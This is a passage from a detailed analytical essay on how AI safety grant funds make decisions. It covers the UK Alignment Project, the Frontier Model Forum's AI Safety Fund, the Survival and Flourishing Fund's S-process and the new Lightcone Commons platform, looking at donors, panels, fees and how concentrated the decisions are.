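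Zhang also makes some grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and his Manifund profile lists him as chair of the investment committee at Founders Pledge, which runs a rival fund for catastrophic risks. Parikh and Habryka are also involved in several of the funds above. Small AI safety funds therefore outnumber the people who run them. An applicant rejected by one fund may be assessed at the next by some of the people who made the first decision.

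### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, set up a much larger pool, the Alignment Project, in July 2025. It funds research on making AI systems do what people intend and on controlling them when they don't. The project began with £15 million and had reached £27 million by February 2026, when the institute announced the first grants.

Sixteen organisations back the fund, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. They include public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, four technology companies (OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic), and private funders such as Schmidt Sciences and Zhang's fund. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. If the other fifteen had given equal amounts, the effective number of donors would be about 12, but they almost certainly did not, so the true figure is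 lower.

The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60 (*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). About one in eight applications made the shortlist, and about three in five of those were funded, so whoever chose the shortlist had most of the power to reject.

The institute did that first screening. Applicants submitted a form with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the timetable and 200 on the budget. Reviewers judged it on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. The published timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the results, so if the institute kept to it, reviewers can have read each proposal only briefly.

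Each shortlisted applicant then spent four weeks improving the proposal with a "research sponsor". Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* specifies that the final panel had to be independent of the sponsors, which kept sponsors from judging proposals they had helped write. At Coefficient, by contrast, one investigator may shape a proposal and then argue for it to a manager.

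The funders could also help choose projects. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says that each one "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", and each could issue a grant on its own terms. This suggests that particular funders paid for particular projects, in which case the Alignment Project was more a shared application process than a single fund. There could then have been anywhere from one to sixteen deciders at the last stage. The institute does not appear to have published how many funders scored applications, or whether any of them funded a project that the panel had marked down. A funder could support one of the 700 or so proposals that had failed the first sift only by looking outside the shortlist.

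The grants reached people whom the smaller funds rarely support. Economists at Yale and MIT are applying incentive theory to the control of AI systems, and researchers at Stanford are trying to make AI training more predictable. Open competition, reviewers from outside the usual circle and the prestige of a government programme could each explain this variety, but their effects can't be separated. The rules also favoured institutions, because the project normally pays monthly in arrears, which a university can manage much more easily than a researcher living on savings. The project therefore could not have replaced the Long-Term Future Fund.

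In February 2026 the institute promised to open a second round that summer, but it now considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026. It expects to run other academic grants. Sixteen funders had depended on one organisation to screen applications, and without it each would need another way to reach the same applicants.

### The AI Safety Fund: same donors, new manager

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The donors were the Forum's four founding members (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), two American foundations, Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt, according to Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023). The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit consultancy with no stake in AI, was the first to manage the fund, which later changed managers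 but kept its donors.

In April 2024, Meridian invited selected researchers to apply for the first round. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes the aim as new methods for testing what AI models can do and what risks they pose. Work funded under Meridian included a 322-question test by the nonprofit SecureBio that measures how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*.

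Meridian then published open calls for a second round in November 2024. In its biosecurity call, it offered grants of $350,000 to $600,000 and promised not to rule out applicants for holding critical views of the fund's donors (AI Safety Fund, *RFP*, 2024). Proposals were due in January 2025. In a notice dated 12 May 2025, the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it was closing because of its own financial crisis. The Forum, which dates the announcement to June, took over the fund and named the second group of grantees in December 2025.

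The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who shared more than $5 million. SecureBio and Nemesys received money again, and tests of dangerous capabilities remained prominent. The grants also cover a wider range of work than before. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, and a University of Toronto team is studying how groups of AI agents punish one another for breaking rules.

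This variety more likely came from the move from invitations to open calls than from the Forum. Meridian had written the calls, set the size of the grants and received the proposals before it closed, and the average grant of at least $450,000 falls within the range it had planned. It's unclear how far Meridian's reviewers had got with ranking the proposals when the Forum took over.

The Forum's plans for the remaining money are better evidence of its own preferences. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, it intends to pay for "narrowly-scoped" projects that address urgent bottlenecks, whereas Meridian had said it was committed to research from across the field. A narrow brief gives more influence to whoever decides what the bottlenecks are, which is now the Forum, whose four founding members are also donors to the fund. Without Meridian between them and the applicants, these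 donors have more influence over the grants, though they have given no more money. There is no sign that the Forum has turned anyone down for criticising them, but an applicant who wants to expose a flaw in one of their models has more reason to worry than under Meridian.

### What contributors can influence

Contributors to a pool can nearly always decide whether to join and whether to give again, but this choice matters more when the gift is large. The average donor to the Emerging Challenges Fund supplied less than 0.05 percent of its money in 2025, so the managers would hardly have noticed if one had left. A gift of $100,000 to the Frontier AI Fund would have been 0.5 percent of what it raised in its first nine months. If one of the largest donors to Zhang's fund gives close to $10 million a year, losing that donor would force Zhang to change his plans, so he has good reason to listen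 to them.

Donors can sometimes earmark a gift, but usually only for a fund as a whole, and even that restriction is not always binding. According to ARM Fund's *AI Risk Mitigation Fund*, the donation website Every.org states in its small print that it must legally pass on gifts to the fund without restrictions, whatever the donor asked for. ARM has also offered another way to give, under which the restriction was binding. Neither option lets donors favour one project over another.

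A seat on the panel gives contributors far more control. The Alignment Project's funders could score applications themselves, and the companies behind the AI Safety Fund now run it through their own association. Both arrangements are open to large institutions, but no fund that accepts small donations appears to offer its donors anything similar.

Many donors would not want a say in which grants a fund makes. EA Funds argues that people who give on their own tend to find the most visible organisations, which are often the ones that least need the money. Its staff see far more applications and can spread the cost of legal checks over many grants. On this view, donors give to a pooled fund to rely on someone else's judgement, and overruling it would defeat the purpose. The argument is strongest for donors who know little about the field, but it doesn't help them decide whose judgement to rely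 on.

Donors could in principle control grantmakers indirectly by moving their money to the pools they prefer. In November 2025, a commenter on a Longview post endorsed its Frontier AI Fund but not its Digital Sentience Fund, fearing that the latter would lead people to study whether today's AI systems are conscious at the expense of longer-term questions. The fund's manager replied that he shared the long-term goal but thought broader research was one of the best ways to reach it. A donor who agreed with the commenter could give only to the Frontier AI Fund. But such choices can discipline managers only if donors know what each pool has funded and different people run the pools. Longview's practice of reporting privately makes the first condition harder to meet, and the overlapping staff of the smaller funds makes the second harder to meet.

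Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to give to effective charities, runs a Risks and Resilience Fund that passes donations to other funds its researchers have assessed. In November 2023 it planned to send half the money to the Emerging Challenges Fund (Townsend, 2023, *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*). The other fund it relied on was the Long-Term Future Fund. Donors therefore left two decisions to others, as Giving What We Can chose just two funds and the grantmakers at those funds chose the grantees.

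Both of those funds are now closing. Donors were still giving, but the managers of each fund preferred to spend their time on something else. Longview has suggested the Risks and Resilience Fund to its departing donors as an alternative, but anything that fund received before October 2026 still goes to the two closing funds. According to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can approached eight potential evaluators to replace them and found only one that was ready for assessment, Longview's fund for nuclear weapons policy. Giving What We Can will hold at least part of the donations received from October 2026 onward until it has assessed more funds in early 2027. If none of them is good enough, its researchers expect to consult experts and choose the grants themselves.

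## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: one main donor and a changing panel

Jaan Tallinn supplied all the money for the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and a panel of twelve recommenders proposed 88 grants worth $34.33 million. The effective number of donors was therefore 1, while the effective number of grantmakers may have been nearly 10. By contrast, four managers at the Emerging Challenges Fund chose grants for some 2,000 donors.

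SFF began with a round of about $2 million in late 2019. By the end of 2024 its rounds had distributed about $111 million, according to the totals in *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Tallinn was not always the only donor. SFF still referred to "Funders" in its announcement for the second half of 2023. For 2026 it again named only Tallinn, expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million, and planned to announce its recommendations in the autumn.

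### How the S-process works

A company called Survival and Flourishing Corp runs the rounds and builds the software. Applicants use one form to apply both to the round and for a speculation grant. A standing group of 30 to 40 "speculators" can approve these quick grants before the recommenders start work. Only applicants who get one can be sure that the recommenders will consider them, so the speculators do most of the screening. The speculators have an incentive to predict what the recommenders will like, although they don't yet know who the recommenders will be.

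Speculation grants are a large part of the total. In 2025, recipients had already received $6.15 million of the money the panel later recommended. A recipient keeps the larger of the speculation grant and the panel's recommendation, so a speculator's decision can override the panel's. For example, the Secure AI Project had a speculation grant of $520,000 when the panel recommended $383,000.

The recommenders skim the proposals, mark the ones they want to investigate and declare conflicts of interest. Their colleagues vote on whether to exclude a recommender with a conflict from a decision. For each applicant they consider, the recommenders then draw a marginal value function, a curve that shows the value of each additional dollar given to that applicant. For the simplest curve, a recommender sets the value of the first dollar, the point at which more money becomes useless, and the shape between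 them. The curve can fall or stay level but never rise.

The recommenders meet several times to discuss disagreements that the software helps them find, and they revise their curves. Meanwhile, Tallinn draws a curve for each recommender showing how much he values letting that person direct each additional dollar. These curves help determine each recommender's budget, which nobody knows until the end of the round.

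An algorithm then gives the recommenders turns. On each turn, it uses one recommender's curves to allocate a small sum, say $1,000, to the project where that recommender values the next dollar most, given what the project has already received from everyone combined. The turns continue until the budgets run out or nothing left seems worth funding. Recommenders gain nothing by multiplying all their values by ten, because the algorithm compares each person's values only with that person's other values.

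The 2025 round also had a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated thirteenth member whose curves averaged those of the other twelve. Tallinn could then adjust the final amounts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund published the results without separating his changes, so outsiders cannot tell how often he departed from the algorithm. He could also fund projects that the process had not selected.

### A project that only one recommender likes

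Suppose three recommenders, Ana, Ben and Carla, have $1 million each and are considering two applicants. All three value the first dollar to a policy institute at 6, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $6 million. Only Ana sees merit in the other applicant, a mathematics project. She values its first dollar at 10, and the value of each further dollar falls to zero at $500,000.

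Under a majority vote the mathematics project gets nothing, because Ben and Carla outvote Ana. When they take turns, Ben and Carla give everything to the institute, while Ana starts with the mathematics project. Each further dollar to mathematics is worth less to her, and she begins to divide her turns between the two once the next dollar is worth the same to her at either. She ends up giving about $333,000 to mathematics and $667,000 to the institute, and then values the next dollar to either at about 3.3.

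| Method | Grant to the mathematics project |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | $0 |
| One pool of $3 million, spent by the average of the three sets of curves | about $43,000 |
| Turns, with $1 million each | about $333,000 |
| Turns, with $100,000 for Ana and $1.45 million each for Ben and Carla | $100,000 |

Averaging nearly eliminates the project because Ben's and Carla's zeros reduce its value to a third of Ana's estimate. The last row shows that the donor can cut the grant by more than two-thirds by trusting Ana less, without expressing any view on mathematics.

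A drawback of turn-taking is that Ben and Carla cannot stop a project they consider harmful. In 2025 the company Ovelle Bio received a recommendation for $667,000 even though at least two recommenders publicly disendorsed it. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, a post by Zach, a recommender in 2026, calls this danger the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each act alone, the one who most overestimates a project decides whether it goes ahead. The discussions reduce the risk because Ben and Carla can try to persuade Ana. Tallinn can also still refuse the grant. Zach also thinks that funding the best projects from several perspectives is generally good, and that foundations tend to settle on a single viewpoint.

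### How much Tallinn decides

SFF divides its panel into three tracks. In 2025, six people sat on the Main Track and three on each of the other two. The Freedom Track covers issues such as free speech and the danger that AI will help governments or companies oppress people. The Fairness Track covers monopoly, discrimination and the interests of poorer countries. Both smaller tracks date to 2024, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026). Recommenders could fund applicants from any track, and many did.

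| Track | Recommenders | Expected total | Recommended | Average per recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | $2.5 million |
| Freedom | 3 | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | $4.7 million |
| Fairness | 3 | $2–4 million | $1.80 million | $0.6 million |

The simulated member directed the remaining $3.58 million. On average, a Freedom recommender directed nearly eight times as much as a Fairness recommender. Tallinn's weighting probably explains much of the difference, though the Fairness recommenders may also have found less that they wanted to fund. If members within each track directed equal amounts, and the simulated member's grants are divided equally among the twelve, the effective number of grantmakers was 9.6. Any inequality within the tracks would lower this number.

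Tallinn also influences the panel before it starts work. According to SFF guidance that Granted AI reproduces, his published priorities, such as speed limits on AI development, play "a guiding role", but recommenders may support work outside them. For 2026 SFF added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, committing money to these causes before any recommender had seen an application. Each round has its own recommenders, and Tallinn is the donor for all three. SFF also tested rules in 2026 to keep advocacy projects from taking a large share of the money, which Zach found confusing.

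Recommenders also have reason to pay attention to Tallinn's views because they compete for his money. Zach argues that they will tend to tell donors what they want to hear and recommend grants that will please them. A Coefficient programme officer has a similar incentive, but only a recommender's budget depends on outperforming eleven colleagues within a few months. Zach still counts the donor's control as one of SFF's successes, since it keeps the giving in line with the donor's views and avoids giving a foundation a lot of power.

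In 2025 Tallinn offered $8.83 million in matching pledges to attract other donors. Grantees could claim the money only by raising funds elsewhere. Each grantee chose how much Tallinn would add to each outside dollar, from 25 cents to $4, and the algorithm favoured those who accepted a match. At the rates they chose, grantees would have to raise about $15.4 million to claim the full $8.83 million. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of AI smarter than humans, had to raise $1.39 million to receive the same amount from Tallinn.

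Matching makes grantees less dependent on Tallinn if it brings in donors who would not otherwise have given to them. It does less to spread decisions about whom to fund, because a donor who gives to an organisation because of the match is choosing from a list that Tallinn's panel drew up, much as Coefficient's partners choose from options its staff prepared.

### How independent the recommenders are

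In 2021 Tallinn chose the panel candidates himself, looking for varied perspectives and a mix of new and returning members, and picked the final list partly at random. For 2026 Ethan Ashkie, who posts SFF's announcements on LessWrong, publicly asked for suggestions for the panel. This widened the search, but LessWrong's readers already include many of the people who work in the field or fund it.

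The panel changes every year, so a rejected applicant can hope for different readers next time. Usually three to six of its six to twelve members have served before. Three of the people named in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) returned in 2025, all to the smaller tracks: Nell Watson and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz to the Freedom Track, and Irene Solaiman to the Fairness Track. At least two of the three people who directed $14 million in 2025 had done the same job the year before. The Main Track changed more, and none of its three named members from 2024 appears among the named members for 2025.

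Some recommenders run organisations that apply to the fund. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, both sat on the Main Track in 2025. MIRI received $1.61 million, of which $1.56 million came from the Freedom Track and only $46,000 from the Main Track. One would expect this split if the conflict-of-interest rules worked. The overlap also shows how few people are involved, since recommenders may soon be colleagues or rivals of the applicants they judge.

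The Main and Freedom tracks both contributed to 46 of the 88 published grants, which gives some idea of how far the tracks agreed. A project could get funding with support from only one part of the panel, but it usually got less. The 30 grants funded entirely by a single track averaged about $150,000, compared with about $510,000 for the rest.

The largest grants suggest more disagreement. Eight organisations received over $1 million, and four of them got around 95 percent or more of their money from one track. The Main Track funded nearly all of the grant to SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, and the Freedom Track funded nearly all of MIRI's. But these figures may exaggerate the disagreement. Once one recommender has given a project a lot of money, another who also likes it will value the next dollar less and may spend elsewhere. The recommenders' original curves would be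 better evidence, but SFF does not publish the full set, although it lets recommenders publish their own.

Discussion makes the panel's judgements less independent, but it can also correct mistakes. In 2026, one recommender drew curves that implied no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. Zach objected, and the recommender raised the limit for some applicants. A commenter who thought they might be this recommender said the original figures had made more sense in context. Oliver Habryka, who has also helped distribute grants through SFF, regards such criticism as one of the method's main strengths. He thinks a foundation's staff present a united front to the donor because they share a reputation, whereas recommenders with different worldviews will point out the flaws in each other's cases.

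### What the panel funded

About 86 percent of the 2025 money went to AI and 7 percent to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The rest went to other causes, including fertility, longevity and forecasting. The effective number of causes was only about 1.3, consistent with the main donor's focus on AI.

The grants within AI were more varied. The panel supported mathematical research on how AI systems might reason, including work led by individual researchers such as John Wentworth and James Payor. It also recommended $783,000 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism and $251,000 for OAISIS, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies. Policy groups received some of the largest sums, including $1.64 million for the AI Policy Institute. The 88 grants had an effective number of about 43, so a few big recipients did not take most of the money.

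It is hard to say how much of this variety comes from having twelve recommenders, since a single manager with $34 million might also have supported journalists and mathematicians. The 30 grants that relied on one track are better evidence of the panel's effect, because a rule requiring broad agreement would probably have eliminated some of them. They account for about $4.5 million, or 13 percent of the total.

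### Thirty hours for 200 applications

A panel can widen the range of funded work only if its members have time to find projects that others would miss. SFF expects each recommender to spend about 30 hours on a round. In 2026 the panel had more than 200 applications to consider even after the speculators' screening, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who has served four times (thezvi 2026, *Introducing Lightcone Commons*). Thirty hours would allow about nine minutes per application if none of that time went to meetings. Mowshowitz consistently spends more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more. Although he already knew many of the applicants, he still felt short of time and thought the process "was clearly breaking down".

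Zach gives a harsher account in *SFF is very suboptimal*. Early in the round, SFF asked recommenders to rate their interest in 150 to 200 applications in an hour, or about 20 seconds each. The applications were so long that Zach thinks he read none in full, and recommenders often relied on AI summaries. The software had many bugs and sometimes lost notes. Zach also thought many recommenders lacked grantmaking experience or misunderstood their own curves, especially for matching pledges. SFF explained those pledges in detail only at the very end.

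The head of Survival and Flourishing Corp disputed parts of this, saying that recommenders had to skim all of the roughly 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025, but form opinions on only 50. They could also divide the work by claiming proposals to investigate. The software's records showed that one of Zach's notes had reverted to an earlier version and three had lost text, and the company offered to help restore them. The head also argued that a shorter application form would attract more careless applications and leave less time for good ones.

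Even a recommender who looked only at the required 50 applications would have just 36 minutes for each in 30 hours, and less after any meetings. Recommenders this short of time have good reason to start with organisations they already know, and those who read the same AI summaries may overlook the same things. Twelve hurried recommenders could therefore make more similar choices than their different backgrounds would suggest. Neither Zach nor Mowshowitz tests this, but a growing number of applications could plausibly reduce the benefit of a large panel in this way.

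Zach is less critical of the grants themselves. He guesses that they achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget, and he thinks SFF does substantially more good than harm. Another recommender from the same round endorsed the whole post. Mowshowitz accepted its specific criticisms but remained positive about SFF overall. Zach blames most of the problems on poor execution and hopes that Tallinn will move to Lightcone Commons, Habryka's platform, which uses the same method.

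A temporary panel causes other problems. Applicants wait five months from the deadline for a decision, although speculators can move faster and approved over $8 million in April and May 2026. Recommenders often don't know which applicants Good Ventures already intends to fund in full. If Tallinn gives to one of those, the main effect may be to save Good Ventures money. A permanent grantmaker can also make conditional or private grants, which is hard for someone who serves for a few months.

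Someone replying to Zach's other post called it an overstatement to say that SFF has no institutional memory, since some recommenders return and the speculators and paid staff stay on. But a temporary recommender cannot create new grantees the way Coefficient's staff do. One commenter, who has tried to start projects in reproductive genetics this way, reported that each grant takes at least days, and more often weeks or months. Without a promised budget, much of that work can go to waste. In 2024 SFF set up a separate Initiative Committee to make grants without waiting for applications, which gives Tallinn another way to fund projects that nobody has proposed to the panel.

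## Lightcone Commons: several donors choosing among several evaluators

In July 2026 Oliver Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, a platform on which any number of donors can use the S-process together. Donors keep control of their own money and decide whose recommendations to follow, if anyone's. By contrast, donors to a pooled fund have to accept its managers, and SFF's panel works mainly for Tallinn. In the announcement, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), Habryka expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round and hoped to run a similar round every three months. Four such rounds would total about $80 million a year, more than twice what SFF's panel recommended in 2025.

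Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit Habryka runs, also operates LessWrong and helped develop SFF's software. Tallinn was the main donor in an earlier programme, Lightspeed Grants, and Lightcone and its donors together picked about five evaluators, according to *Launching Lightspeed Grants Apply by July 6th*. Applications for the first round of Lightcone Commons closed on 23 August 2026. By mid-November the donors had settled the grants, and a report on them was on the Lightcone Commons website. The sums below come from Habryka's tentative July list, which donors could change until the round ended.

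### How donors use evaluators

Anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year can join after an introductory call with Habryka. Donors can then read every application and almost every evaluation before deciding how much, if anything, to give.

Each evaluator writes a funding order, which lists how they would spend the money if they were the only donor. It serves the same purpose as an SFF recommender's curves. A donor can rank projects the same way, or rank evaluators instead. Suppose a donor with $3 million trusts Dana most, but thinks that after her best $1 million of recommendations, the rest are only as good as Eli's. Dana directs the first $1 million, and she and Eli split the other $2 million equally, so Dana directs $2 million in total and Eli directs $1 million.

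Donors can also bring their own evaluators, such as their foundation's staff. Habryka estimates that a donor needs two or three hours for a round if they already have an evaluator they trust, about ten if they have to choose among evaluators they don't know by reading evaluations and watching recorded debates, and about 50 if they pick projects directly. Busy donors therefore have a strong reason to follow someone else's judgement.

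At the end of a round, all the donors see the grants they would make. If one of them changes anything, the others can respond, and the round closes only when each has approved their own list. They then have two months to pay, and Habryka will bar anyone who doesn't from future rounds.

### Splitting the bill

When two donors like the same project, each has a reason to wait. If the other pays for it, the one who waited has more left for projects that nobody else wants. Lightcone Commons deals with this by making donors share the cost of a project in proportion to their total budgets for the round. Take a donor with $10 million and another with $5 million:

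| What the donors want | $10 million donor pays | $5 million donor pays | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both want to fund the project up to $100,000 | $66,700 | $33,300 | $100,000 |
| The smaller donor would go up to $150,000 | $66,700 | $83,300 | $150,000 |
| The smaller donor leaves the round | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| The smaller donor stays but cuts their budget to $2.5 million | $80,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |

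In the second row, the smaller donor pays the last $50,000 alone because the other donor does not want to go that far.

If the smaller donor leaves, the project keeps its full funding as long as the larger donor still wants it. The larger donor then has to provide another $33,300, which comes from the projects they rank lowest. The rule therefore protects projects with several backers from a donor's withdrawal by shifting the loss to other projects.

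The last row matters because the rule counts only money brought to the round. The budgets in the example match what Tallinn and Moskovitz tentatively pledged. Moskovitz would therefore pay a third of any project they both wanted, even though Good Ventures gives far more to AI safety than Tallinn does.

A donor can still cheat by leaving a project out of their order and hoping that someone else will pay for it. Mowshowitz, one of the first evaluators, accepts that people could game the system somewhat, but thinks others would notice. A donor who noticed could cut their own contribution before the round closed. Lightcone Commons calls the rule imperfect but good enough and very flexible.

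Evaluators share costs in the same way. If two evaluators each have $2 million and both recommend $1 million for the same institute, each contributes $500,000 and has $1.5 million left for other projects. When evaluators agree on popular grants, each has more left for unusual ones, which it can fund without persuading anyone else.

### What the fees reward

Donors pay a fee of 5 percent on top of their grants. Evaluators get 2 percent of the money that goes through them, and the platform, which handles contracts, payments and final legal checks, gets 3 percent. Donors who give large amounts get discounts. Without discounts, the fees on $20 million of grants would be $400,000 for the evaluators and $600,000 for the platform.

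If seven evaluators directed equal shares of that $20 million, each would earn about $57,000 a round. Habryka tells evaluators to expect at least 40 to 50 hours of work when they start and another 20 to 30 each round, and says many will spend much longer.

The fee rewards an evaluator for winning donors' trust. An evaluator who directed all of Tallinn's $10 million would earn up to $200,000, while one who directed the $100,000 from Andreas Stuhlmüller, the smallest donor on the list, would earn $2,000. Zach worried that SFF's recommenders would tell the donor what he wanted to hear, and evaluators have a stronger reason to do so when their pay depends on it. Having several donors helps, because an evaluator Tallinn distrusts can seek support from the others.

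The fee is 2 percent whichever projects an evaluator chooses, so it gives evaluators no direct reason to prefer famous organisations. But it does not pay for the extra work that small grants take. Twenty grants of $50,000 earn an evaluator $20,000, the same as a single grant of $1 million. Habryka thinks many of the most effective grants are small, but evaluators will have to look for them out of conviction or to build a reputation. The fee also discourages evaluators from advising donors to keep their money, since they would give up 2 percent of whatever the donors would have spent.

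### Eight donors

Habryka listed eight tentative donors for the first round:

| Donor | Expected amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5 million |
| An anonymous donor | at least $3 million |
| Another anonymous donor | at least $2 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $2 million |
| ARM Fund | about $2 million |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | about $200,000 |
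| Andreas Stuhlmüller | about $100,000 |

These add up to $24.3 million. Tallinn's share is 41 percent. The effective number of donors is about 4.0, compared with 1 for SFF's 2025 round. Caleb Parikh heads both funds on the list, and counting them as one donor lowers the effective number to 3.8.

The round depended on its two largest donors more than these figures suggest, because Tallinn pledged his $10 million on condition that others gave another $10 million. The other seven donors had offered $14.3 million. Without Moskovitz's $5 million, they would have offered $9.3 million, so his withdrawal could have cost the round $15 million unless someone else covered the shortfall. If Chen is right about their exposure to AI, a crash in valuations could also reduce both men's wealth at once.

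The list of donors will also change. The Long-Term Future Fund is spending the last of its money, so it cannot contribute for long. Moskovitz intended to give $10 million over the first year if the first round went well.

Moskovitz's $5 million is small compared with what Good Ventures spends on AI through Coefficient, but it could give applicants whom Coefficient rejected a second chance at his money if he follows other evaluators on the platform. If he brings in Coefficient's staff as his evaluators, the same people will choose the grants as before.

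### Seven evaluators

Seven evaluators had agreed to take part by the time of the announcement:

- Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who has served on four SFF panels
- Yafah Edelman, chief strategy officer at Epoch AI
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of MIRI
- Nate Soares, MIRI's president
- Caleb Parikh, head of the Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund
- Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a blogger
- Habryka himself

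Katja Grace, lead researcher at AI Impacts, had agreed to join later rounds.

The length of this list says little about how concentrated the decisions are, because donors choose how much money each evaluator directs. With the July budgets, the effective number of donors is always about 4.0, but the effective number of deciders could be almost anything from 1 to 7, or higher if donors bring evaluators of their own:

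| How the eight donors choose grants | Effective number of deciders |
|---|---|
| All follow the same evaluator | 1 |
| Tallinn divides his money equally among the seven, and everyone else follows one of them | 2.3 |
| Each donor picks projects directly, with Parikh choosing for both funds | 3.8 |
| All divide their money equally among the seven | 7 |

Even if the score were 7, not every applicant would have seven chances. Evaluators do not have to consider every application, and Mowshowitz plans to leave out most projects outside the areas he knows. If the others do the same, only one of the seven may cover an applicant's subject, much as a researcher seeking funding from Coefficient has only one team to apply to.

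Specialising gives evaluators more time for each application, which SFF's recommenders badly lacked. But according to a commenter on Habryka's post, at least one SFF recommender investigates each application in the round. Lightcone Commons does not promise this, so an application on an unfashionable subject could go through a round without any evaluator reading it.

By default, all the donors and evaluators can see each evaluator's funding order. They can therefore check how correlated the evaluators' judgements are, which outsiders cannot do for SFF. If two evaluators have nearly the same order, a donor gains little variety by dividing money between them.

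### How applications reach the evaluators

Lightcone's staff read each application when it arrives, give it several ratings of one to five stars, and label it by subject. Evaluators see these ratings and labels, along with a score from Pangram, a tool for detecting AI-written text. They can ignore all of this, so the staff have less formal power than SFF's speculators.

The ratings could still have a large effect. Habryka hopes to attract thousands of applications, and an evaluator with 30 hours to spare will be tempted to start with those that have the most stars. If all the evaluators do this, they will overlook the same projects, even if their views differ. A commenter on the announcement asked whether the staff would rate only clarity and completeness or also a project's likely impact. Rating impact would make the staff grantmakers of a sort, although no donor had chosen to follow them.

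Lightcone also imported recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, so applicants rejected by one funder could reach other evaluators without filling in another form. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* describes a separate fund, sponsored by the research nonprofit Ought, that takes applications through the platform. These applications also enter the main round. Evaluators can recommend organisations that never applied.

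Donors can also give budgets to "direct grantors", regrantors who can pay a project immediately. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round also allocates money to it, the first $10,000 of that money goes back into the grantor's budget. Grantors can therefore keep reusing the same money if later rounds fund the projects they chose, but otherwise they run out unless a donor adds more. Each donor decides whether to review these grants before they go out. Habryka kept the scheme small in the first round, but he eventually wants most successful applicants to get some money within two weeks of applying.

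### Grants that other donors cannot block

A donor on Lightcone Commons can decline to fund a project but cannot stop anyone else from funding it. Lightcone may decline to send a grant through its own nonprofit or company, but the donor can then pay the recipient directly.

This makes it easier to fund projects that most people would reject. According to Habryka, Tallinn has funded longevity research and a campaign to give rivers legal rights, alongside his much larger giving to AI safety. If any of eight donors could veto a grant, few projects this unusual would be likely to get funded.

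The same freedom makes harmful grants harder to stop. On Lightcone Commons, a project that seven donors consider dangerous can go ahead if the eighth is willing to pay, whereas Tallinn's refusal is final at SFF. Habryka has also made discussion among evaluators optional, unlike at SFF, and relies on donors to trust silent evaluators less. That may work with donors who read the debates, but a donor who has two hours for the whole round is unlikely to notice who stayed silent.

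### How neutral the platform is

Lightcone Commons describes itself as the latest in a line of "opinionatedly neutral" projects that help people who disagree work together. Its rules fit that description fairly well. Evaluators can recommend anything, donors can fund anything, and the platform charges the same 3 percent fee whichever evaluator a donor follows.

Habryka nevertheless has a lot of influence over how the rules work in practice. An evaluator can join only if a donor brings them or Habryka personally selects them. He also competes for donors' trust with the evaluators he selects, and earns 2 percent of any money he wins. He holds the introductory calls with new donors, his staff rate the applications, and he can remove a donor if the final negotiations make no progress. An established foundation can avoid most of this influence by bringing its own staff. Newly rich donors who know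 nobody in the field will probably choose from Habryka's list, and these are the donors Mowshowitz most hopes the platform will attract.

Most of the people on that list come from the intellectual community around LessWrong. Yudkowsky and Soares are both from MIRI, and if they would make much the same choices, an even split among the seven evaluators is closer to 5.4 independent deciders than to 7. At least four of the seven had already directed grants through SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund or the ARM Fund, so some applicants will be applying to the same grantmakers again through a new website.

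Habryka also named ten people he hoped to recruit, including the head of a safety team at Google DeepMind, a hedge fund manager and a journalist. None of the ten had agreed. They would broaden the range of jobs and experience, but most of them are also well known on LessWrong.

Members of one community can disagree sharply about which projects are worth funding but may still overlook the same problems. SFF's Fairness Track guarantees that someone on the panel will consider some other concerns, such as discrimination. Habryka has dropped tracks because he thinks neutral infrastructure should not favour particular topics, so such concerns will have an evaluator only if he recruits one or a donor brings one.

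At least five of the seven evaluators help to run, or helped to found, nonprofits that rely on donations, so they also have an interest in where donations go. In *Giving Tuesday*, Mowshowitz (2026) asks for $650,000 for his own organisation, Balsa Research, which campaigns to reform American shipping law. In the same post, he promises advice on Lightcone Commons and other places to give. He is open about both roles. Habryka's announcement doesn't describe any process like SFF's votes on conflicts of interest, so donors have to judge conflicts for themselves, which they can do only if they know about the evaluators' connections.

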